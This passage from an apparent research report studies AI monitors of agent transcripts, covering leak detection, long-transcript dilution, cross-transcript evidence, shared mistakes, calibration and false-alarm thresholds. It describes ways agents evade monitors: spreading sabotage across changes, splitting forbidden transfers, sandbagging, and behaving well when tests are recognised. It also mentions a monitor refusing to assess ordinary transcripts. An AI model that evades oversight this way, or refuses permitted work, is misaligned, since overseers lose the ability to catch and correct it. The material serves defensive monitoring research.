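Here $\text{TV}_K$ is the largest difference that a monitor with a given body of knowledge could exploit.

To measure these parts, Xu built a test in which TV is known exactly. A customer of a shared AI service asks for their own data, such as their delivery address, and the assistant replies with a value. In the harmful transcripts, that value belongs to another customer. The monitor sees only the request and the reply. This kind of leak comes from a fault in the service rather than a scheming agent, but the monitor still has to judge from one transcript whether something went wrong.

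Xu drew up four equally plausible values for each of 40 fields. If the leaked value is a random one of the four, nothing in the reply gives it away. If it comes from a different field, the reply is absurd, such as a delivery address of "O+", which is a blood type. The table shows balanced accuracy and its shortfall, in percentage points:

| Leaked value | Ceiling | Ceiling with general knowledge | Monitors' average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
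|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, right kind | 50 | 50 | 50.6 | 50 | 0 | About 0 |
| Always the same one, right kind | 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 0 | 50 | About 0 |
| Wrong kind | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 0 | 0 | 39.1 |

In the middle row, anyone who knew which value the leaks always showed could catch every leak, but general knowledge about addresses wouldn't help. In the bottom row, a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field gets every case right, but nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%.

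The nine models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and Xu detected no relationship between capability and the size of the shortfall (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). With so few models, the study could have detected only a large effect. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.57 to 0.74, so more capable models could still have a considerably smaller shortfall.

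Xu then told the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Across seven of the models, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. The same instruction did not help when the leaked values were random but of the right kind (50.3% before, 49.2% after). This is reassuring because an improvement there would have meant the test contained an unintended clue.

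Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to a lack of capability, because the models applied the check much better once someone had named it. But thinking of the check unprompted may take ability too, and the models had little chance to do so because the 40-token limit on verdicts left almost no room to reason in writing first. None of the models was recent, and a current model that reasons before answering might need no hint. The remaining 16 points could also reflect a lack of ability, or some other missing instruction.

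### Comparing two runs

Some misbehaviour can be detected only by comparison. For example, a single transcript doesn't reveal deliberate underperformance, because it doesn't show how the agent would have done in other circumstances. Xu tested the value of such a comparison on the data leaks by rerunning the same request with different data from the other customer. If the reply changes, it depends on data it shouldn't.

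| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A real second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

With one transcript and the rule, the monitor had to imagine the second run. This was useless, because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. The monitors needed both the missing information and an instruction on how to use it. (The bottom row covers only six models.)

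This remedy doesn't work equally well for every behavior or monitor. Xu repeated the test on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe. Given a second run and a rule, monitors averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on data leaks, did no better than chance.

Detection also depends on what the monitors compare. When they compared only the requested value, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When they compared the whole reply, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of harmless cases, because the wording changes from run to run. An agent that recognised the rerun as a test could also behave well in it.

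Researchers can use the same approach with agent transcripts. They can run each monitor with and without the missing information, and with and without a named check, before blaming its misses on a lack of ability.

### Long transcripts

A monitor can also miss evidence it would have caught in a shorter transcript. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety filters, models that classify text as safe or unsafe, by placing a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varying the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. The average catch rate fell from 76% to 25%, while accuracy on safe text hardly changed.

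The drop could have come from the length or from the shrinking share of harmful text. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole length with copies of the harmful passage. The catch rate then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution, although length also had some effect. One filter, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, lost only 15 points even with the Wikipedia text, so comparing the filters on short passages would have given misleading results for long ones.

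These filters look for harmful content, which is simpler than following an agent's actions. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Claude models on transcripts of an agent that pays a user's debts to friends. In the harmful versions, for example, the agent sends money to a slightly misspelt address or splits a forbidden transfer into smaller ones. The researchers lengthened the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches.

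For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the average suspicion scores of harmful and harmless transcripts, on a scale from 1 to 5, shrank to almost nothing above 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes gave the harmless transcripts higher scores than the harmful ones. These monitors became suspicious of harmless activity, whereas Chen and colleagues' filters had mostly become too lenient in long texts. At a fixed false-positive rate, suspicion of harmless activity also causes misses, because the developer has to raise the threshold.

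Yang, Muhamed and colleagues largely restored the difference by having one model extract the relevant facts and another score them. But they wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of misbehaviour, so the improvement may come partly from telling the model what to look for, as in Xu's test. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder types, which suggests that a monitor still needs some minimum ability. A more general version of the method also seems to help. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, a first monitor selected excerpts and a second scored them. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor, this caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the next-best method in one coding test.

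Some failures in the bank-transfer test were refusals rather than failures of comprehension. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any of the shorter transcripts with split transfers, apparently because it took the question as a request to help with money laundering. Researchers who counted these refusals as low suspicion scores would mistake them for a lack of ability.

### Evidence in several transcripts

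Sometimes no single transcript contains enough evidence, even though the whole collection does. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues give the example of a person preparing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In separate conversations, the person asks for a script that encrypts files, instructions for recovering encrypted files, and a web page demanding payment. The first two requests could easily come from an ordinary user.

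Stein and colleagues hid six such conversations among up to about 600 harmless ones. They scored monitors by average precision, which is higher when the harmful conversations are ranked nearer the top and would be about 0.01 for a random ranking. In the largest collections on biological misuse, a monitor that read one conversation at a time scored close to zero. Their own system, Meerkat, which groups similar conversations and then has an agent search the groups for suspicious combinations, scored 0.142. That is much better but still leaves a reviewer with many false leads.

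Their test concerns misuse by a person, but an agent could spread out its sabotage in the same way. Xu cites a study by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which agents spread an attack over several changes to a program. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. Showing monitors more of the history worked less well.

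Ability also matters here. On one of the hardest cases, Meerkat with GPT-5.4 did better than chance in one run out of ten at low reasoning effort and in five out of ten at the highest. But more reasoning can help only if the monitor has access to the other transcripts.

### Mistakes that similar models share

A monitor may also accept an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one. This depends on how similar the two models are, which is a different matter from how capable either of them is. To measure similarity, a researcher has to allow for chance, because two accurate models will agree most of the time anyway. A simple measure is

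$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually matched on 91%, κ would be 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for whether two models make the same wrong choice and how confident they are. Nine models then judged other models' answers without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, the more accurate of the two.

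Models similar to the judge might get higher marks because they are more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. They also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Developers often monitor a new model with an older one of their own, which could make shared mistakes more likely. But these tests used exam-style questions, so the effect on monitoring for misbehaviour could be larger or smaller.

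### Why the candidate measures rise together

Even after a researcher has dealt with these other causes, the abilities are hard to separate. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks, ranging from academic knowledge to office work and coding. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a similar figure, a median of 0.73, for a different set of benchmarks.

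This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Epoch AI points out that correlations rise when a benchmark covers models from a wide range of dates. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on nearly any test, even if the tests measure different skills.

Suppose that only task expertise affects misses, with a correlation of −0.8. If general capability has a correlation of 0.79 with task expertise, it will still have a correlation of about 0.79 × −0.8 = −0.63 with misses. With nine monitors, the 95% intervals would be roughly −0.96 to −0.29 for expertise and −0.91 to 0.06 for general capability. These intervals would overlap too much for the study to show whether expertise or general capability affects misses.

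This is why the link between time horizons and uncaught side tasks in METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) doesn't show that general capability is the cause. Kezendirane's finding that the best worker was also the best monitor has the same weakness.

Putting both measures into one regression helps, but at a price. If their correlation is $r$, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

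$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2}$$

For $r = 0.79$, the factor is about 2.7, so the study needs about 2.7 times as many models for the same precision. For $r = 0.95$, it needs about ten times as many.

Restricting the study to models of similar capability lowers the correlation, but it can also remove the differences the study is meant to explain. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors, so a study of those three would have almost no variation to analyze. The researcher has to choose models that match on general capability but differ clearly in something else.

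### Matching on general capability

Some models have strengths and weaknesses that their general capability doesn't predict. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that benchmark scores mostly reflect one general dimension, along with a weaker second one. Several Claude models did better on computer-use tasks than their general scores would predict, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics. The second dimension was only borderline significant, so differences of this kind are modest. Researchers would have to measure each monitor's expertise on the work being monitored and pick the pairs that differ most.

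A good arrangement is to have each monitor watch both the work it is good at and the work it is bad at. Suppose that two monitors have the same general score, but one is better at database work and the other at accounting. If expertise matters, their miss rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Misses in database work | Misses in accounting work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor better at databases | 20% | 45% |
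| Monitor better at accounting | 40% | 25% |

Both monitors miss 32.5% on average, so general capability can't explain the pattern, and neither can one kind of work being harder to monitor. Another difference between the two models could still explain it, such as one having seen more fraud cases in training. To reduce that risk, researchers could take two copies of the same model, train one to do accounting and give the other the same amount of unrelated training. The training should cover only how to do the work, since examples of misbehaviour would teach monitoring directly.

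Everything else, including the prompt and the evidence, should stay the same, as in Kezendirane's comparison. Each monitor also needs its own threshold, set so that all monitors have the same false-positive rate on harmless transcripts, because Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between misses and false alarms in AutoMonitor-Bench.

The transcripts need checking for accidental clues. In an early version of Xu's test, two leading models judged all 40 fields free of such clues. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings, including one that a particular model could not be helped.

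### Separating the effects

The researcher can then estimate all the effects together with a logistic model, which predicts the chance of a miss. Let $p$ be the chance that monitor $m$ misses misbehaviour that agent $a$ has completed in task $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 G_a + b_2 G_m + b_3 X_{mt} + b_4 W_a + b_5 C_a + u_a + v_m + w_t$$

$G_a$ and $G_m$ are the general capability of the agent and the monitor, $X_{mt}$ is the monitor's expertise at the task, $W_a$ is the agent's awareness of being watched, and $C_a$ is its concealment skill. The last three terms in the equation allow for differences between agents, monitors and tasks that the measures don't capture. A study can also add terms for transcript length, access to the agent's reasoning and the similarity of the two models' mistakes.

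Each coefficient gives the effect of one measure while the others stay fixed. If $b_3$ were −0.7 per standard deviation of expertise, for example, a monitor with one standard deviation more expertise would have about half the odds of missing something, so a 50% miss rate would fall to about 33%.

The model has a separate term for each general score because Engels and colleagues found that capability can help one side more than the other. If only the gap between the scores mattered, $b_1$ and $b_2$ would be equal in size and opposite in sign, which a study can test with its data.

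To test the effect of awareness, researchers can tell the agent about the monitor in a random half of the runs, although an agent may behave differently when it works this out for itself. They need to measure concealment skill separately, with different tasks and different monitors. If they measured it by how often the agent got past the same monitors, they would be using those monitors' misses to predict the same misses. Concealment skill should be easier to separate from general capability than task expertise is, because stealth rates don't rise steadily with capability.

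### Predicting new pairs

A developer wants to know how a monitor will do against an agent that nobody has tested it with, so the statistical model should be tested on agents and monitors that weren't used to fit it. Suppose a study has ten agents and ten monitors, which makes 100 pairs. The researcher sets aside two agents and two monitors, fits the model to the 64 pairs that involve none of them, and predicts misses for the four pairs in which both the agent and the monitor are new. Repeating this with different agents and monitors set aside covers all 100 pairs in 25 rounds.

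Testing the predictive model on randomly held-out transcripts would be much too easy, because it would already have been fitted to other transcripts from the same agent-monitor pair and could predict well just by learning that pair's usual miss rate. Closely related models cause a similar problem, so different reasoning settings of one model should go into the same group. A model that serves as both agent and monitor has to be held out in both roles.

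The researcher can then compare a version that uses only the general scores with versions that add expertise, awareness or concealment. If adding expertise improves the predictions for new pairs, expertise is worth measuring even if it correlates closely with general capability. In Zhu's results, for example, standard statistical criteria indicated only one factor behind the benchmark scores, yet three factors predicted the scores on a left-out benchmark slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did. For the benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the share of variation explained rose from 77% to 81%. The advantage held for linear methods but reversed for decision-tree methods, so researchers studying monitors should check that their result doesn't depend on the fitting method.

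Good prediction doesn't prove causation. If the models with the most expertise had also seen more examples of sabotage, expertise would predict misses without causing them. The experiment with two copies of one model would be better evidence of a cause.

### How many models are enough?

A study can cheaply collect thousands of transcripts. Xu made about 27,000 model calls for roughly $6. More transcripts from the same monitor give a more precise estimate of that monitor's performance, but they don't show whether other monitors with the same expertise would perform similarly.

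Suppose that miss rates vary between monitors with a standard deviation $s$, and that the study tests $M$ monitors on $n$ harmful transcripts each. The standard error of the average miss rate $p$ is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{M} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Mn}}$$

Take $s$ as 15 percentage points and $p$ as 40%:

| Monitors | Transcripts per monitor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 5.3 points |
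| 9 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 18 | 100 | 3.7 points |

Doubling the number of monitors cuts the error by almost a third, while collecting a hundred times as many transcripts hardly reduces it. The number of monitors matters in the same way when estimating the effect of a monitor's general capability, because each monitor has only one general score. Ten agents and ten monitors make 100 pairs, but they provide only ten values for the monitors' capability.

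A study that correlates two measures across models needs about ten models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.8, about 29 for a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for 0.3. It needs more models to separate the effects of measures that rise together. Models from the same family tend to share strengths and mistakes, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

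The problem is easier for task expertise if each monitor watches several kinds of work, because the study can compare the same monitor's performance across them. The study then needs many kinds of work as well as many models. If it covered only databases and accounting, a researcher couldn't tell whether the result would hold for a third kind of work.

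## Can a suspicion score be read as a probability?

A suspicion score usually can't be read as a probability. A monitor can rank transcripts well while giving scores that are far too high or too low. Even a score that matches the true frequencies on a test set will be too high in real traffic, where misbehaviour is much rarer. Choosing which transcripts to review takes only a good ranking and a well-chosen threshold, but a developer needs actual probabilities for other decisions, such as whether an alarm justifies stopping the agent automatically.

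### Ranking and calibration

Suppose that three invented monitors score the same 200 transcripts, half of them harmful:

| Monitor | Score | Transcripts with that score | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| C | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| C | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

Monitor A separates the two groups perfectly, but its scores are badly calibrated. A score of 0.3 should mean that 30 of the 100 transcripts are harmful. Monitor B is perfectly calibrated but useless. Monitor C is calibrated and ranks transcripts fairly well.

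Monitor A is easy to fix by replacing 0.3 with 1 and 0.1 with 0. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that rescaling never changes the AUC if it keeps the scores in the same order. But rescaling can't fix monitor B, because it can't separate transcripts with the same score.

Good calibration can also hide a predictable failure. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right. All its wrong answers confuse minutes with hours. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could pick out the errors. Similarly, a monitor could be calibrated overall but very poor at detecting one kind of sabotage.

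### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows where scores go wrong. The researcher groups transcripts by score and plots each group's average score against the share of the group that is harmful. If the monitor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the same information as a table, for a model that compared 490 pairs of answers and stated the probability that the first would win:

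| Average stated probability | How often the first answer won |
|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.88 | 0.76 |

The stated probabilities were too high at both ends of the scale. In the middle, a higher probability didn't mean a more likely win, since the 0.69 group won less often than the 0.43 group.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the size of each group. It depends somewhat on how the researcher chooses the groups. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by always predicting the average, as monitor B does.

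The Brier score avoids that loophole. It is the average squared difference between the score $s_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a monitor that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the Brier score has three parts. Miscalibration raises it, separating harmful from harmless transcripts lowers it, and the third part depends only on prevalence. For the three invented monitors:

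| Monitor | AUC | ECE | Miscalibration | Separation | Prevalence part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Monitors A and B have the same Brier score for opposite reasons, so it is best to report the AUC as well.

### From a test set to real traffic

Calibration on a test set depends on the share of its transcripts that are harmful. If half are, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the transcript is harmful. In real use, the evidence in the transcript is the same, but there may be 9,999 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. The odds are then 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%.

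In general, if $s$ is the calibrated score, $\pi_0$ the prevalence in the test set and $\pi$ the prevalence in real use, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

For a test set that is half harmful, the correction gives:

| Score on the test set | Probability if 1 in 100 is harmful | Probability if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
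|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 50% |

At the lower prevalence, a transcript needs a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being harmful. The correction doesn't change the order of the transcripts, so the reviewers would still read the same ones.

The formula requires the real prevalence, which developers rarely know. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the score of 0.9 would mean a 0.9% probability of harm, ten times as high. The formula also assumes that harmful and harmless transcripts in real use each resemble those in the test.

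Afrin and Shihab tested a method that estimates the new prevalence from unlabelled scores. Their models judged whether answers were correct, so prevalence here means the share of correct answers. When only the prevalence changed, the method reduced the average Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, about a third of the improvement possible with the true prevalence. When the models moved to a different kind of task, the method gave a worse Brier score than leaving the scores uncorrected in 49% of cases.

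Reviewers can measure the probability of harm for the transcripts they read. In the opening example, they found 6 harmful transcripts among the 100 flagged that day, so a flagged transcript had a 6% chance of being harmful, whatever score the monitor gave it. After a month they would have read 3,000 transcripts, enough for rough estimates across several ranges of suspicion scores.

Calibration measures change with prevalence. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested models on 400 transcripts of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of them with a planted fault. One 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of the 400, including all the fault-free ones. Its expected calibration error was only 0.15, because it usually stated 90% confidence in its verdict and was right about three quarters of the time. If only 5% of the transcripts had contained faults, it would have been right about 5% of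 the time, and its Brier score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.74.

### When to refit the threshold

A threshold set by counting false alarms doesn't require calibrated scores, but it holds only for the conditions in which the developer set it. METR therefore fits a separate threshold for each pairing of agent and monitor. The 0.12 threshold mentioned earlier was for one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor.

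Monitors use the scale differently. At a threshold of 0.5, the six models Quan and colleagues tested flagged between 2% and 35% of harmless responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored most harmless responses near zero, while GPT-5 Nano's scores for them were spread across the whole range. Scores also depend on the agent, since one with unusual working habits will get higher scores for innocent work.

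A change in the mix of tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a threshold flags 0.05% of harmless transcripts in routine coding and 1% in security work, where innocent actions look more alarming. If security work grows from 5% to 20% of the traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises from about 0.1% to 0.24%. At 100,000 transcripts a day, reviewers would get about 240 false alarms instead of 100, even though neither the monitor nor the agent has changed.

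Even a software update can shift the scores. Mohammadi ran one model with the same prompt in August and October, but used a newer version of the software that runs the model in October. The model flagged 33 of the 100 fault-free transcripts the first time and 23 the second. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring a fresh set of harmless examples and recalculating the threshold after any change to the model or prompt.

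The developer also has to know that the examples are harmless. METR could be fairly sure of this because it had given the agent only the main task. In real traffic, using only transcripts that reviewers have cleared would set the threshold too high, because reviewers mostly read transcripts with high scores. A random sample avoids this bias but may contain undetected misbehaviour. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one harmful transcript about a quarter of the time. With a target of 0.1%, only the top three or so scores determine the threshold, so one harmful transcript could raise it noticeably.

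### How many harmless transcripts are needed?

If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless transcripts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So a developer needs about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. With about 120 harmless runs, METR could at best have shown that the rate was below 2.5%.

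In Mohammadi's example of this uncertainty, the best monitor raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free transcripts, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate still went up to 3.6%. (This is slightly more than 3/n because the interval is two-sided.) If 5% of real transcripts had faults, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the monitor's alarms could be correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the lower figure would be about 0.2%.

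Requiring no false alarms at all is also a harsh test. A monitor with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 transcripts without one. With a larger sample, the developer can allow a few:

| False alarms seen | Harmless transcripts needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 0.04% |
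| 10 | 17,000 | 0.06% |

The larger samples let the developer use a lower threshold, and so catch more misbehaviour, while still showing that the rate is within the limit. But the transcripts have to be independent. Three thousand runs of the same ten tasks would provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Guarantees for a threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The developer scores $n$ harmless transcripts and then calculates, for each new transcript $x$,

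$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless transcripts scoring at least as high as } x}{n+1}$$

The monitor flags $x$ if $p(x)$ is at most the target rate α. If the new transcript is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of flagging it is at most α. The p-value $p(x)$ is not the probability that the transcript is harmless.

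For a target of 0.1%, the developer needs at least 999 harmless transcripts, since even a score above all of them gives $p = 1/1000$. This is fewer than 3,000 because the guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With a particular sample of 999, there is a 37% chance that the true rate is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

Bista and colleagues tested the method on models that detect phishing and spam emails, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the false-alarm rate on new emails was 4.0% with an ordinary threshold and 0.8% with the conformal one, while the catch rate fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the catch rate fell from 89% to 56%, too low to be useful. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the developer has to check separately how much the monitor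 still catches.

GPT-4o lost so much because it used only 10 different scores, which left few places to put the threshold. Tied scores also cause trouble when reviewers can read only the top of the queue. In a separate test with some randomness in GPT-4o's answers, averaging three scores per email instead of using one raised the catch rate from 29% to 73%, with false alarms still at about 0.5%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new harmless transcripts could swap places without changing the statistics. If harmless traffic changes, the limit on the false alarm rate rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic. With a strict target of 0.1%, a distance of 1% raises the limit to 1.1%, which allows eleven times as many false alarms. Bista and colleagues saw a milder failure when they set the threshold on one collection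 of legitimate emails and tested it on another. Against a 1% target, the false alarm rate reached 2.1% for a small specialised model and 1.7% for GPT-4o, while Claude stayed within the limit.

Sometimes the failure is easy to notice, even without knowing the correct labels. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a conformal method that returns a set of plausible labels for each input. Under normal conditions, the set should be empty at most 10% of the time. On a different dataset, it was empty 96% to 100% of the time.

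A developer can track the share of transcripts that are flagged. When misbehaviour is very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so a jump in that share from 0.1% to 0.3% probably means that harmless traffic has changed. It could also mean that the agent is misbehaving more, so someone should read a sample of the new flags before raising the threshold.

### How well calibrated are models as judges?

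Models that judge other models' work are often overconfident, according to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found the same when models estimated whether a coding agent would succeed. Their calibration was worse when they saw the finished solution than when they estimated before the work began, and best when they were prompted to be adversarial. Scores can also be too low. *HalluScan* (2026) tested six methods for detecting false statements by models, and one mostly gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20 where the actual rate was 39% to 69%. That method still had the second-best AUC.

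For misbehaviour, Quan and colleagues measured the calibration of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training it to detect reward hacking. They took its score from the probabilities it gave to the words "yes" and "no", and tested it each time on a collection left out of the training:

| Collection | AUC before | AUC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code (arithmetic puzzles) | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.282 | 0.031 |
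| MALT (agent transcripts) | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.177 | 0.091 |
| TRACE (coding-agent transcripts) | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.281 | 0.430 |
| School of Reward Hacks (short tasks) | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.340 |

Before training, the model ranked the Countdown responses almost perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 classified only 76% of them correctly. Training improved both ranking and calibration on the first two collections. On TRACE, it improved the ranking slightly but made the calibration much worse. Across all six collections, the average AUC rose while the average Brier score got slightly worse, because the trained model was much more confident in some of its mistakes.

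Mohammadi's best monitor, a model with 14 billion parameters, had an ECE of only 0.033, yet it missed 41 of the 50 transcripts in which the agent invented a promise or claim in its reply. In one of the missed transcripts, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription that was not in the records, and the monitor was 92% confident that nothing was wrong. Dey and colleagues describe this kind of hidden failure.

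### Calibration and capability

More capable models tend to have better (lower) Brier scores, with exceptions. Afrin and Shihab had 13 models judge answers in eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarising. The average Brier score was 0.414 for eight small models, 0.299 for four stronger ones and 0.232 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only Claude did better than the 0.25 a judge would get by ignoring the answers and always giving a probability of 0.5. Part of its advantage may come from better ranking.

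A correction learned on one kind of task often failed on another. One standard method made the small models' Brier scores worse in 34% of transfers, and on average it harmed the stronger models. Afrin and Shihab got much better results by using just 16 labelled examples from the new task for temperature scaling, which moves every score towards or away from 0.5 by multiplying its log-odds by one fitted factor. Halving the log-odds, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.75. Temperature scaling made the small models' results worse in only 9% of cases. But a monitor's developer couldn't simply label 16 transcripts from real traffic, because they would almost certainly all be harmless.

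ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but not further at the highest (0.121). Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, yet Claude Opus 4.6 matched its Brier score of 0.103, which suggests that Claude judged its own confidence better.

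Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. Someone choosing a monitor from that result would have rejected it, but in Quan and colleagues' tests it had an AUC of 0.960, almost the highest of the six models, and the fewest false alarms at a threshold of 0.5. Stated confidence in quiz answers is therefore a poor guide to a model's suspicion scores, which a developer has to measure on transcripts.

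## How many false alarms can a small review team afford?

A team that can read 100 of every 100,000 transcripts can handle a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Many studies measure catch rates at false-positive rates of 5% or 10%, which would give that team thousands of false alarms a day. Every monitor catches less at the stricter limit, but some lose much more than others. A capability gap that hardly affects the catch rate at 5% can reduce it by nearly half at 0.1%.

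### Why most flags are false

The share of flagged transcripts that are really harmful is called the precision. It depends on the prevalence π, the catch rate $c$ and the false-positive rate $f$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the opening example, ten of the day's 100,000 transcripts are harmful. If the monitor catches six of them, the precision at different false-positive rates is:

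| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Flags that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 38% |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also catch fewer than six. Even at 0.1%, about 94% of the flags are false. A better catch rate would barely change that. A monitor that caught all ten would still produce 100 false alarms, so only 9% of its flags would be real.

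This argument comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000) applied it to intrusion detection systems, which search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces the calculation. It assumes 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the system raises 100 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches both intrusions. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He also expected security staff to start ignoring a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. (How well reviewers do with a queue of mostly false alarms is a separate question.)

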